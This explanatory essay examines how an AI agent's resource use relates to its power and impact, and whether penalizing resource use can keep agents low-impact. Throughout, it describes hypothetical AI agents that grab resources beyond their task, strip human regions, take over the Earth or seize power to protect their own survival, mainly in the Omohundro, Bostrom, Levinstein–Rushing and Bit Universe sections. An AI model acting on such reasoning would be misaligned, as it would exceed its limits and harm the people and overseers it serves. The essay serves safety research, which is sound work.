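# Why an AI agent's resource use tracks its power and impact, and where the link fails

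## Resources, power and impact: the claim to be explained

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Money, energy and computing power help with almost anything, so an agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess both have a reason to gather them. AI safety researchers mostly raise the thesis as a worry, since a machine with a harmless goal might gather far more resources than its owners would like. But the thesis also suggests a safety measure. If gaining power and changing the world generally take resources, people might limit an AI agent's effects by penalizing its resource use.

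Designers would like to tell an agent to do its job and change little else, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to specify this, because "change" is very hard to define and measure. Energy, money and computing time are easier to measure, so designers may want to use them as a proxy for change. Whether that works depends on how closely resource use tracks power and impact, and why.

### The agent and its job

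*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an artificial agent as, very roughly, an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Suppose a company owns two hundred cars and tells such an agent to paint them pink. Versions of this example are common in writing about AI safety, usually with every car on Earth. A page on LessWrong, a forum where much of that writing appears, summarizes the request as "Just paint all cars pink." The difficulty is getting the agent to do only that. It could paint everything in the neighbourhood, to be sure of including anything that might count as a car. It could use white paint and pink lamps, because white paint is cheaper. Or it could build tiny machines that paint cars and copy themselves, even after the last car is pink.

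Nothing in the agent's goal rules these out. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, here pink cars. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, here the share of the two hundred cars that end up pink. Two hundred pink cars score 1 whether or not the town has run out of electricity. Tarsney assumes that an agent picks whatever gives the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is, and grants that this is a substantive assumption. On that assumption, even a modest job can take a lot of effort, since one more check or coat of paint slightly raises the expected utility. Other goals have no maximum score. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes "resource-hungry" goals, for which an extra unit of time, energy or material can produce an extra unit of utility, such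 as one more paperclip for an agent that values paperclips.

A resource is anything an agent can hold and use to expand what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might end civilization, lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation. Some resources, such as pink paint, serve few goals. Money is an all-purpose resource because it can buy paint, labour, a second workshop or a lawyer, and so raises the chance of success at nearly any goal. Computing power is especially important to an AI agent, which cannot run without it. A person who has eaten enough gains little from more food, but *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, points out that an agent with more computing power can run larger swarms, reason in more steps and keep more in memory.

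Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Resources increase it, and Tarsney notes that information and better thinking do too. An agent can also gain power without spending resources, for example if it is given the password to the company's bank account. Impact is how much an agent's actions change the world, especially what others are able to achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure* has a similar emphasis and proposes penalizing changes in the ability to reach goals. An agent can have a lot of one of these three and little of another. If it buys ten thousand litres of paint and locks them in a warehouse, it has a large resource and the power to repaint many buildings, but its only impact so far is a local paint shortage.

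### Doing the job and little else

One way to make an agent do just its task is to list what it must not do, such as paint the houses, use poisonous paint or run anyone over. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out that such a list has to grow with the agent's power, because a more powerful agent can do harm in more ways.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems safe, describes the alternative, a low-impact agent built to do its task while changing little else. Such an agent would look for the way of painting cars that has the smallest side effects, so it would avoid self-copying machines, which have large ones. The hope is that "big" is a simpler idea than "bad". Which changes are bad depends on everything people value, and a list of bad changes protects only against the ones somebody thought of. An agent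 that avoids all big changes would also avoid the big bad ones, including those missing from the list.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the design as a formula:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R scores the impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts against the task. In a made-up example, u is the share of cars that end up pink. An ordinary paint shop gets u = 0.99 with R = 1, and the self-copying machines get u = 0.9999 with R = 1,000. The machines score higher on the task alone, but with μ = 0.001 the paint shop scores 0.989 and the machines score slightly below zero, so the agent picks the paint shop. With μ = 1, the paint shop scores −0.01, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. With μ at one in a million, the machines score about 0.999 and the paint shop about 0.990, so the agent picks the machines.

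Armstrong and Levinstein also want u to have a ceiling, as it does here, because an agent with a limitless task score could always find a gain large enough to outweigh the damage. In *Low-impact agency*, their review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider starting μ at a very high value and lowering it until the agent does the job. They warn that this assumes there is a safe and useful range between "does nothing" and "does harm", and that it may be hard to find.

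### Why impact is hard to measure

Most of the difficulty lies in R, which Naiff and Goel divide into the choice of a baseline, the choice of a measure, and the agent's ability to predict the effects of its actions.

An agent's impact has to be measured against a baseline, and every candidate baseline causes problems. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to cancel out its own good results. An example on Arbital is an agent that cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the world's death statistics where they were. Naiff and Goel also consider a baseline in which the agent does nothing from now on, but for a self-driving car entering a bend, that would mean a crash.

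Measuring the difference is no easier. Every action moves atoms, which move other atoms. If any change counts, every action has the maximum impact, and the penalty then has no effect on which one the agent picks, according to Arbital. If the amount of matter moved counts, an agent might calculate that its work will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Naiff and Goel explain that the death of every human would look trivial next to that much displaced mass. So the measure has to include something about what people care about. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about existing impact penalties, which weakens the hope that "big" would be much simpler than "bad".

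Chaos can also give a trivial act large consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Few people would call the breakfast a high-impact act, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for changes that someone could predict in advance. In one of their proposals, the agent estimates millions or billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and keeps the odds on all of them close to what they would be if nobody had switched it on.

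### The meter as a stand-in

A resource penalty is a term in an agent's objective that subtracts value for the resources the agent uses, such as a set amount for each kilowatt-hour, dollar or hour of processor time. It replaces R in the formula. This is attractive because the designer can measure electricity use without a theory of what people value or a forecast of an election.

The forum post *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* similarly proposes limiting how far an agent can shift local entropy production, roughly the rate at which useful energy turns into waste heat, from what it would be if the agent did nothing. Its author conjectures that economically useful work needs a much smaller entropy budget than an existential disaster would. The proposal still needs a baseline, and the author gives no measurements to support the conjecture, but anyone who relies on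 a resource penalty has to believe something like it. Some descriptions of a safe agent also include limits on resources alongside low impact. The LessWrong page on painting cars, for example, says the agent should not want to control more resources than the job needs and should check with its user before taking on new ones.

On two accounts of impact, the electricity and computation that meters record are at best evidence of an AI agent's impact, not part of it, just as a fuel bill is evidence of how far someone drove. Armstrong and Levinstein leave the AI's own electricity consumption out of their long list of facts because it depends too directly on whether the AI is on. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for pricing the risks of what agents do, treats payments, emails and database changes as side effects and puts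 no price on an agent's internal reasoning.

The meters also miss some resources. No meter records human cooperation, and a meter that records spending misses whatever an agent has accumulated but not yet spent.

### Three links

If resource use is evidence of impact, something must connect the two. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, and it runs through three statements:

- Resources increase what an agent can do.
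- Agents with many different goals therefore acquire them.
- Acquiring and using them changes what others can do.

These claims often appear together, but each needs its own support. They appear together in the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's example of a chess robot that seeks money and computing power to help it play chess (*Rational agents have universal drives*, Self-Aware Systems, 2013).

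Resources don't always help an agent, though it seems obvious that they would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a resource may be irrelevant to the goal, may be expensive, or may come with constraints and risks. For example, an agent that has to paint two hundred cars gains nothing from a second warehouse of paint if the first holds enough.

In the standard wording of the thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent is likely to pursue. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad also cares about other people's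 welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may pass up something useful because taking it would harm something else the agent values. Thorstad adds that the amount of money or power at stake also matters. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control over humanity.

The painting agent can have several goals in this sense. Extra money would help it finish, but if its designer also penalizes it for every dollar it spends, it has a reason to do without the money. The argument for a resource penalty starts from the agent's motives, and the penalty therefore changes the motives the argument relies on.

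How an agent's resources affect others depends partly on whether the resources are rivalrous, meaning that one agent's having them leaves less for everyone else. Paint and electricity on a strained grid are rivalrous, but a manual on spraying cars is not, because the agent can copy it and the previous owner still has one. The effect also depends on how the agent uses the resources, since an hour of computing time can go into choosing a paint color or breaking into a bank's computers.

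### Two directions of inference

A designer might conclude from this that high resource use means high impact and that low resource use means low impact. These are separate claims, and either can hold while the other fails. The first fails if the company's agent runs up a huge electricity bill by drying every car in a heated booth, because little changes outside the workshop. Anyone who took the bill for a sign of danger would have raised a false alarm. The second fails if the agent uses almost no resources but sends one very persuasive email that leads the town council to require every car in town to be pink.

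Someone who only watches the meter for signs of trouble can use both conclusions. A safety penalty relies mainly on the one about low use. It pushes the agent toward plans that use few resources, so those are mostly the plans the agent carries out, and the town is safe only if they are also low-impact. The penalty fails at its purpose if some low-use plans have drastic effects. If some high-use plans are harmless, the company only loses a little efficiency and its cars dry in the open air.

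Naiff and Goel defend the use of stand-ins with the example of the moon. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would upset so many things they do care about that a measure of impact can reasonably include it. They consider a stand-in good if a big change in it goes with a big change in something that matters. For resources, this means that high use goes with high impact. A stand-in can meet this condition and still miss a catastrophe, since the moon would look the same throughout a nuclear war. The three links also support only the claim about high use. They start with an agent that gathers many resources and trace what follows, whereas a resource penalty assumes that an agent can't do much with very few.

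## Why more resources help with almost any goal

The first of the three links, that resources increase what an agent can do, rests on a short argument in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes its two central sentences. In the first, Omohundro observes that all computation and physical action take space, time, matter and free energy, meaning energy that can still do work. In the second, he concludes that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

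### Omohundro's argument

Those sentences are part of a longer argument about what AI systems of any design would become. Omohundro presented it in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The argument starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Once capable enough, the system can change its own software or hardware. It has a strong reason to improve itself, because an improvement such as a faster algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. It also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is, because a careless change to the goal would spoil all its later actions.

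A self-improving system would remove habits that waste resources. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with no exploitable flaws like this one behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to come close to doing that.

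An AI agent values resources because they help it achieve its goal, and they help with almost any goal. If the goal is only about chess, harm to people doesn't count against a plan for getting more resources.

The step about wasteful habits is the easiest to doubt. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if someone clever offers it the right bets. If it never meets such a person, or refuses all bets, it may do better to stay inconsistent than to spend effort fixing its beliefs. But the conclusion about resources hardly depends on this step, because an inconsistent agent still needs electricity, just as people with thoroughly inconsistent preferences still find money useful.

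Omohundro calls resource acquisition a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it can suggest an appetite. Filing a tax return helps people with very different goals stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file tax returns. Arbital makes the same point about plane tickets, which passengers buy to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying them. So an agent that wants paperclips would gather steel only as long as this led to more paperclips, and it would not tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal.

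In a later version of the argument on his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro adds that agents prefer to get resources early, because they can use them for longer and nobody else can take them first. He also describes a drive toward efficiency, because an agent that spends resources once to discover a better algorithm benefits from it for the rest of its existence. This makes it harder to judge an agent by what it consumes, since the same motive leads it to gather energy and to get more out of each unit.

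Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, accepts that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers these irrelevant to most real systems.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's 2012 thesis is stricter because it requires a convergent instrumental goal to be useful across a wide range of situations as well as final goals.

Bostrom observes that people tend to gather far more resources than they need to live, much of it because wealth brings status, friends and partners. A superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better than any human, might have no rivals and nobody to impress. Even so, Bostrom gives two reasons to think it would keep gathering resources after it had enough computers to run its own mind.

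The value of a resource depends on what its owner can make of it. Someone with only a shovel can do little with a mountain of iron ore. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything. It could run its own mind faster or for longer, build backup systems, or strengthen its defenses. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

The other reason is that acquiring resources would come to take little effort. Bostrom imagines spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. An agent would only have to produce the first successful one, and the copies would then settle a large part of the universe. With so little effort required, even a small benefit would make the resources worth acquiring. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant stars to power computers that work out how best to run the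 planet, and could use the extra resources to build defenses around it. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking the paperclips, like the painting agent with its extra coats, as long as it had no better use for them.

Impatience would not necessarily stop the expansion either. Suppose an agent values anything that happens a year from now at 90% of what it would be worth today. It considers launching another spacecraft in t years, at a cost of c at that time, for a gain of g after allowing for the journey. To the agent today, the launch is worth

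0.9ᵗ × (g − c)

This shrinks toward zero as t grows but stays positive whenever g is larger than c. Bostrom points out that an impatient agent discounts the future cost as well as the future gain.

All of this assumes technology that nobody has yet. Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, or that can't turn raw matter into something useful. If an agent starts late, its rivals may have already taken everything within reach. By this argument, an AI system today has a reason to want more money or processor time when these are easy to get, and a much weaker reason when they are hard to get.

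### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI with a goal as innocent as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might decide to consume the Earth. It would use the material to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give a milder example, in which an AI that proves theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers.

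Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

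The proof took far fewer resources than Minsky's machine might have used, but nobody could have known this beforehand, and an agent has to plan with what it knows. Suppose the machine had put its chance of success at 60% with one large data center and at 95% with a whole planet of them. Using the planet would have raised its chance of success by 35 percentage points, and a machine that valued only the proof would have had no reason to give that up. Once it had a proof, more computers would only have let it check the proof again, as with the agent that had its 32 paperclips.

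### The argument as a formula

The idea common to these examples fits in one formula. Let B be an agent's budget, the amount of some resource it holds. Let U(p) be how well a plan p serves the agent's goal, and V(B) the best result the goal allows with that budget:

V(B) = the highest U(p) among all plans p that cost at most B

With a larger budget, B′, the agent can still carry out every plan it could carry out with B, and perhaps some new ones. Its best available plan therefore can't be worse than before, so V(B′) is at least as high as V(B). This holds for any goal, provided the agent can leave unwanted resources unused without penalty.

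Suppose the available resources rise from 5 units to 12, and four agents have different goals. The first wants to prove theorems, each of which takes one unit. The second wants a bridge, which takes 10 units, and has no use for half a bridge. The third wants to heat a house, which takes 3 units. The fourth wants silence, which takes none.

| Goal | Result with 5 units | Result with 12 units | Gain |
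|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems | 5 theorems | 12 theorems | 7 theorems |
| Build a bridge | No bridge | Bridge | From failure to success |
| Heat a house | Warm house | Warm house | None |
| Have silence | Silence | Silence | None |

The extra resources help two of the four goals and hurt none. The amounts also matter. The bridge builder would gain nothing from a rise from 5 units to 9, because it still couldn't build a bridge, or from 12 to 20, because it would have nothing more to buy. So the formula establishes that extra resources never hurt, while Omohundro's "almost any goal" is a further claim about which goals agents have and how many resources they already hold. Bales and colleagues similarly argue that the thesis as a whole should be judged by whether resources help with the goals future AI systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general.

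Uncertainty makes Omohundro's claim more plausible than the table suggests. Suppose each heater takes 3 units and has an independent 10% chance of breaking down. With 5 units, the agent can run one heater, and the house has a 90% chance of staying warm. With 12 units, it can run four, which would all break down only once in 10,000 cases, so the chance rises to 99.99%. The agent that seemed to have enough therefore gains a little from having more units. Even the agent that wants silence might use more resources to thicken its walls if it expected noisy neighbors.

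In the extreme case Arbital describes, an agent has a use for every joule of energy because, for any plan it might choose, a slightly better plan uses one more joule. In the formula, V then rises with every additional unit. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent that wants a single button to stay pressed could burn up another star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. But Arbital expects an agent with a small, bounded task and a penalty on its impact to acquire only the minimum it needs.

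How soon V levels off also depends on how many uses a resource has. Omohundro describes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent moves resources between its parts until the last unit adds the same expected utility in each. If a chess robot's last hour of computing adds 0.02 expected wins when spent searching for moves and 0.05 when spent studying openings, the robot should move some time from search to study. More computing time stops helping only when it adds nothing in any use, which is why all-purpose resources stay valuable for much longer than pink paint.

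The formula also covers the drive toward efficiency. If the bridge builder finds a way to build with half the material, it can build its bridge with 5 units instead of 10. A meter would still record no more than 5 units, although the agent can now do something it could not do before.

The condition that unwanted resources are no burden often fails in small ways. Owners have to store and guard what they have, and a traveler with a thick wallet attracts thieves. Bostrom mentions a similar exception for information. In the standard models, knowing more never makes an agent worse off, but these models assume that the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that others can't read its mind. If they can, their reactions to what it knows may leave it worse off.

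### Three meanings of power

The formula describes what an agent can achieve for itself. Whether the agent also gains power over people depends on what "power" means. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three meanings in *Robustness and Resource Control*.

Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. Controlling all the iron on Earth would count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, however useful the moon might be to the agent. When people worry about AI, they mostly have this kind of power in mind.

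Goal-robust power means being in a good position to achieve one particular goal even if things go wrong. If two people take the bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi can still catch the flight. A chess player who controls the center of the board also has this kind of power, because they will have good replies to unforeseen moves.

An agent has goal-agnostic power relative to an observer if that observer, without knowing the agent's goal, would still expect it to get what it wants because its position is useful for many different goals. Of the three, this is the closest to power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and the one Omohundro's argument supports most directly. Survival gives an agent a lot of goal-agnostic power, and money gives it somewhat less.

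Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable AI with a distant goal to seek robust plans, which can still succeed when something unexpected happens, as it does in almost every long plan. But what makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. A car helps someone get to work on time only if that person can drive, and money is little help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk.

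The taxi money shows that a resource can provide robustness without control. It makes the traveler's plan safer even if the bus arrives on time and the money is never spent, but it doesn't give the traveler control over anything other people need.

The presidency is an example of control without robustness. A president can move money and goods and direct other people, but someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press would be worse off as president. Levinstein and Rushing guess that the great majority of people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming president. The budget formula explains the difference, because a person can leave $10 million in the bank, but a president can't set aside the duties and the reporters. Gaining money is therefore much less likely than gaining political power to make an agent worse off.

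Gaining control also takes time and effort that an agent could spend on its goal. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π could face a similar choice. Instead of seizing chip factories and their silicon supply, it might help maintain an economy that keeps making better chips, or spread hardy microbes across the galaxy to calculate π.

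These alternatives are less reassuring than they seem. Spreading microbes across a galaxy would use an enormous amount of matter, and an agent that wanted to be sure an economy never failed might have to control much of it. Levinstein and Rushing themselves describe cases in which taking over would be among the best plans, such as when the AI regarded people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

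## A model in which agents strip resources from places they do not care about

The budget formula doesn't specify where an agent's extra resources come from or who had them before. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model that covers this. They wanted to turn Omohundro's argument into theorems and find out whether a powerful agent with no interest in people would leave them alone. In their model it would not, because the agent takes anything useful from a place if it can do so using few resources. They admit that the mathematics is easy and that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model is still useful because it makes clear what the argument has to assume.

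### Regions and resources

The universe in the model consists of n regions, such as a mine, a town and a factory. Each region i has a state sᵢ. At each time step the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a stock of resources. At each step it allocates some of them to regions and keeps the rest. Its options in a region depend on what it has allocated there, so it can't dig in the mine without a drill. The agent puts resources Rᵢ into region i, and its action there returns resources Nᵢ, which may be fewer or more than Rᵢ. Its stock at the next step is everything it kept plus everything that came back. A technique for making steel also counts as a resource if the agent needs it to turn ore into steel.

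At some point the agent halts, and only the state of the universe at that moment matters to it. Its utility is a sum over the regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent can foresee the result of every plan, and it carries out one with the highest U.

An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. An agent indifferent to the town gives it the same score whether it is thriving or in ruins, so anything the agent does there is a means to something elsewhere.

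In a null action, every resource that comes back was already there when the agent started (Nᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ). Painting the town hall is a null action, but digging copper out from under it is not.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used (Nᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ) and at least one action brings in something new. For example, mining with a drill is a cheap lunch if the drill comes out undamaged along with some ore. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that takes no resources, like picking up coins from the pavement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since making them uses energy that they later return. But their formal definition excludes this example, because it requires every action to return what it used, and the energy used to make a panel comes back only in later steps.

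### Three theorems

A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that the plan leaves idle.

If the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i (Theorem 1).

This is because an optimal plan that gets nothing from region i is still optimal after the lunch is added. The lunch uses only idle resources and returns them, so the rest of the plan goes ahead as before. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent doesn't care what happens to region i. The result is weak, since the agent might just as well pick the old plan. But a free lunch is compatible with every plan, so where one exists the result holds whatever the agent wants from the other regions.

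Theorem 2 gives the agent a reason to take the lunch. Let u be the highest utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that a compatible cheap lunch in region i would pay for. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

U(b) > u

then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i. A plan that gets nothing from the region can't score above u elsewhere, the plan with the lunch does, and region i adds the same amount to both.

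Theorem 3 drops indifference, and it is the most important of the three for people who hope that an AI will care about them a little. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and the worst score the agent could give region i, which is the most it can care about what happens there. If

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

then every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in region i.

Suppose the agent scores the town from 0 for ruins to 10 for perfection, and the factory will score 50 without the town's copper and 65 with it. If the agent takes the copper, its total score is at least 65, even if the digging ruins the town. If it leaves the copper, its total is at most 60, so it takes the copper. If the copper raised the factory's score only to 58, the theorem would not apply, and the agent's choice would depend on how much the digging damaged the town.

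All three theorems prove only that the agent takes something. A non-null action could be demolishing the town for its copper, buying a truckload from a willing seller, or carting away scrap. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example to support the claim that the agent strips a region bare.

### The Bit Universe

In the example, called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it gives 1s in some regions more weight than 1s in others.

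Suppose region A has four bits at 0, each worth 1 to the agent once set to 1. Region H, where the humans live, has four bits already at 1, each worth w. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to set the other two. It can set more of A's bits by burning bits in H.

| Plan | Energy spent | Utility | With w = 0.4 | With w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave H alone | 2 | 2 + 4w | 3.6 | 4.4 |
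| Burn two bits in H and one in A | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Burn all four bits in H | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For every two bits it burns in H, the agent can have one more 1 in A, so it gains 1 and loses 2w. It strips H completely if w is below 0.5 and leaves it alone if w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with u = 2, U(b) = 4 and Δu = 4w. Stripping H also uses twice as much energy as sparing it, so in this example someone monitoring energy use would be rightly warned.

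Theorem 3 doesn't always give the exact threshold. Suppose two of A's bits are already disordered and w is 0.4. Leaving H alone gives 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and burning two of H's bits gives 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, so the agent burns two. Theorem 3 does not apply here because the gain in A is 1 and Δu is 1.6. An agent can value a region more than what it could gain elsewhere and still take some of the region's resources, because it loses only part of that value by doing so.

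Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that H is not safe at any weight, because the people there have their own preferences about its bits. Suppose the people have set H's bits to 0101 and want to keep them that way, while A again has four bits at 0. With w at 0.8, the agent burns both of H's 0s for use in A, which leaves the people with X1X1. With w at 2, the agent cares more about H than about A. It burns three of A's bits and uses two of the three units to turn H's 0s into 1s, which leaves the people with 1111 instead of the pattern they wanted.

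### Leaving people alone, or trading with them

Some writers expect a superintelligence to leave us alone because it will have better things to do. Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that AIs will leave the Earth "and never look back" because they will have the whole universe to expand into. He compares this to humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, where our species began, and suggests that nobody wants to go back there.

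Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take resources from both space and the Earth. To show that it would spare the Earth, Tipler would have to establish that the Earth's resources aren't worth collecting. Each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. Humans already extract a surplus from the Earth with much cruder tools than a superintelligence would have. Tipler's comparison doesn't support his claim much either, since millions of people still farm the Rift Valley.

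In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how much energy an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Similarly, the small size of the loss doesn't give the AI a reason to accept it.

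The same figure gives some hope when combined with the idea behind Theorem 3. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its energy would leave the gap if it valued sunlight on Earth more than about half a billionth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about us could easily keep us alive, but doesn't think developers know how to build one that does.

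The AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent machines would tend to behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that the agent in their model would trade, but only while trade brings in more than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race.

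Defenders of trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But this compares trading only with not trading, and not with taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

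### What the result depends on

The agent strips H in the Bit Universe partly because burning a bit takes no energy. Suppose the people in H defend their bits, so that the agent gets only one unit of energy for every two bits it burns. Stripping H then gives a utility of 3 instead of 4, and the agent does it only if w is below 0.25. If the defenses use up all the energy the agent could gain, it leaves H alone even when w is 0. So people can protect a region by increasing the energy needed to strip it, as well as by making the agent care about it.

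Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, examines this possibility using the example of an AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc. The AI would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. It therefore trades if people can credibly threaten to punish theft, for example by cutting off its electricity.

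Thompson then supposes that people lose their defenses one at a time. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, the AI limits what it takes so that they stay. If there is no rival, a patient AI still takes only part of what people produce so that they will produce more next year. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can refuse to make more than they need to live on unless it pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. On this account, the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

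This shows that a greedy and very powerful AI need not cause the worst outcome. But it assumes that people's future work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. Suppose a town would give the AI 3 units of metal a year for ten years, and demolishing it would yield 20 units at once. A patient AI would leave the town standing because it would get 30 units that way. But if robots on the same land could produce 5 units a year, demolition would yield 70 units over the ten years, so patience would give the AI more reason to demolish the town.

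The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also has only one planning agent. Other agents can be features of a region if the planner can predict their reactions, but the model doesn't analyze their plans as it does the planner's. Thompson mentions the economist Joshua Gans's argument that an AI might refrain from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs, which it might be unable to control. The planner in the Bit Universe has nobody to delegate to, so this risk can't arise there.

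Because utility depends only on the final state, harm along the way doesn't lower the agent's utility if the region recovers before the agent halts. It could flatten the town, use the land for a century and then rebuild every house. Speed doesn't matter either, so a lunch that takes a million years has the same utility as one that takes a day. The model also can't represent an agent that refuses to steal whatever the result, unless the state of a region includes a record of how it came about.

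The division into regions is another simplification, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, because the physical world has no such boundaries. In the model, what happens in one region can affect another only through the agent's stock of resources. Real mines pollute rivers, so an agent might harm the town without taking anything from it. It might also spare the town's forest because felling the trees would flood a factory downstream. An indifferent agent in the model has no reason to act in the town except to get resources from it, so the connection between resources and impact is largely built into the model. We can't use it to estimate how often an agent would change the town for other reasons.

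Finally, no real system can find the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a capable system that only approximates their agent would still strip a region if it could work out how, but they don't say how capable it would have to be.

### Does the model show that AI is dangerous?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the model does not show that AI agents in general will seek power. Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 unsurprising because an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as Thorstad cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But the argument that AI will seek power is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people.

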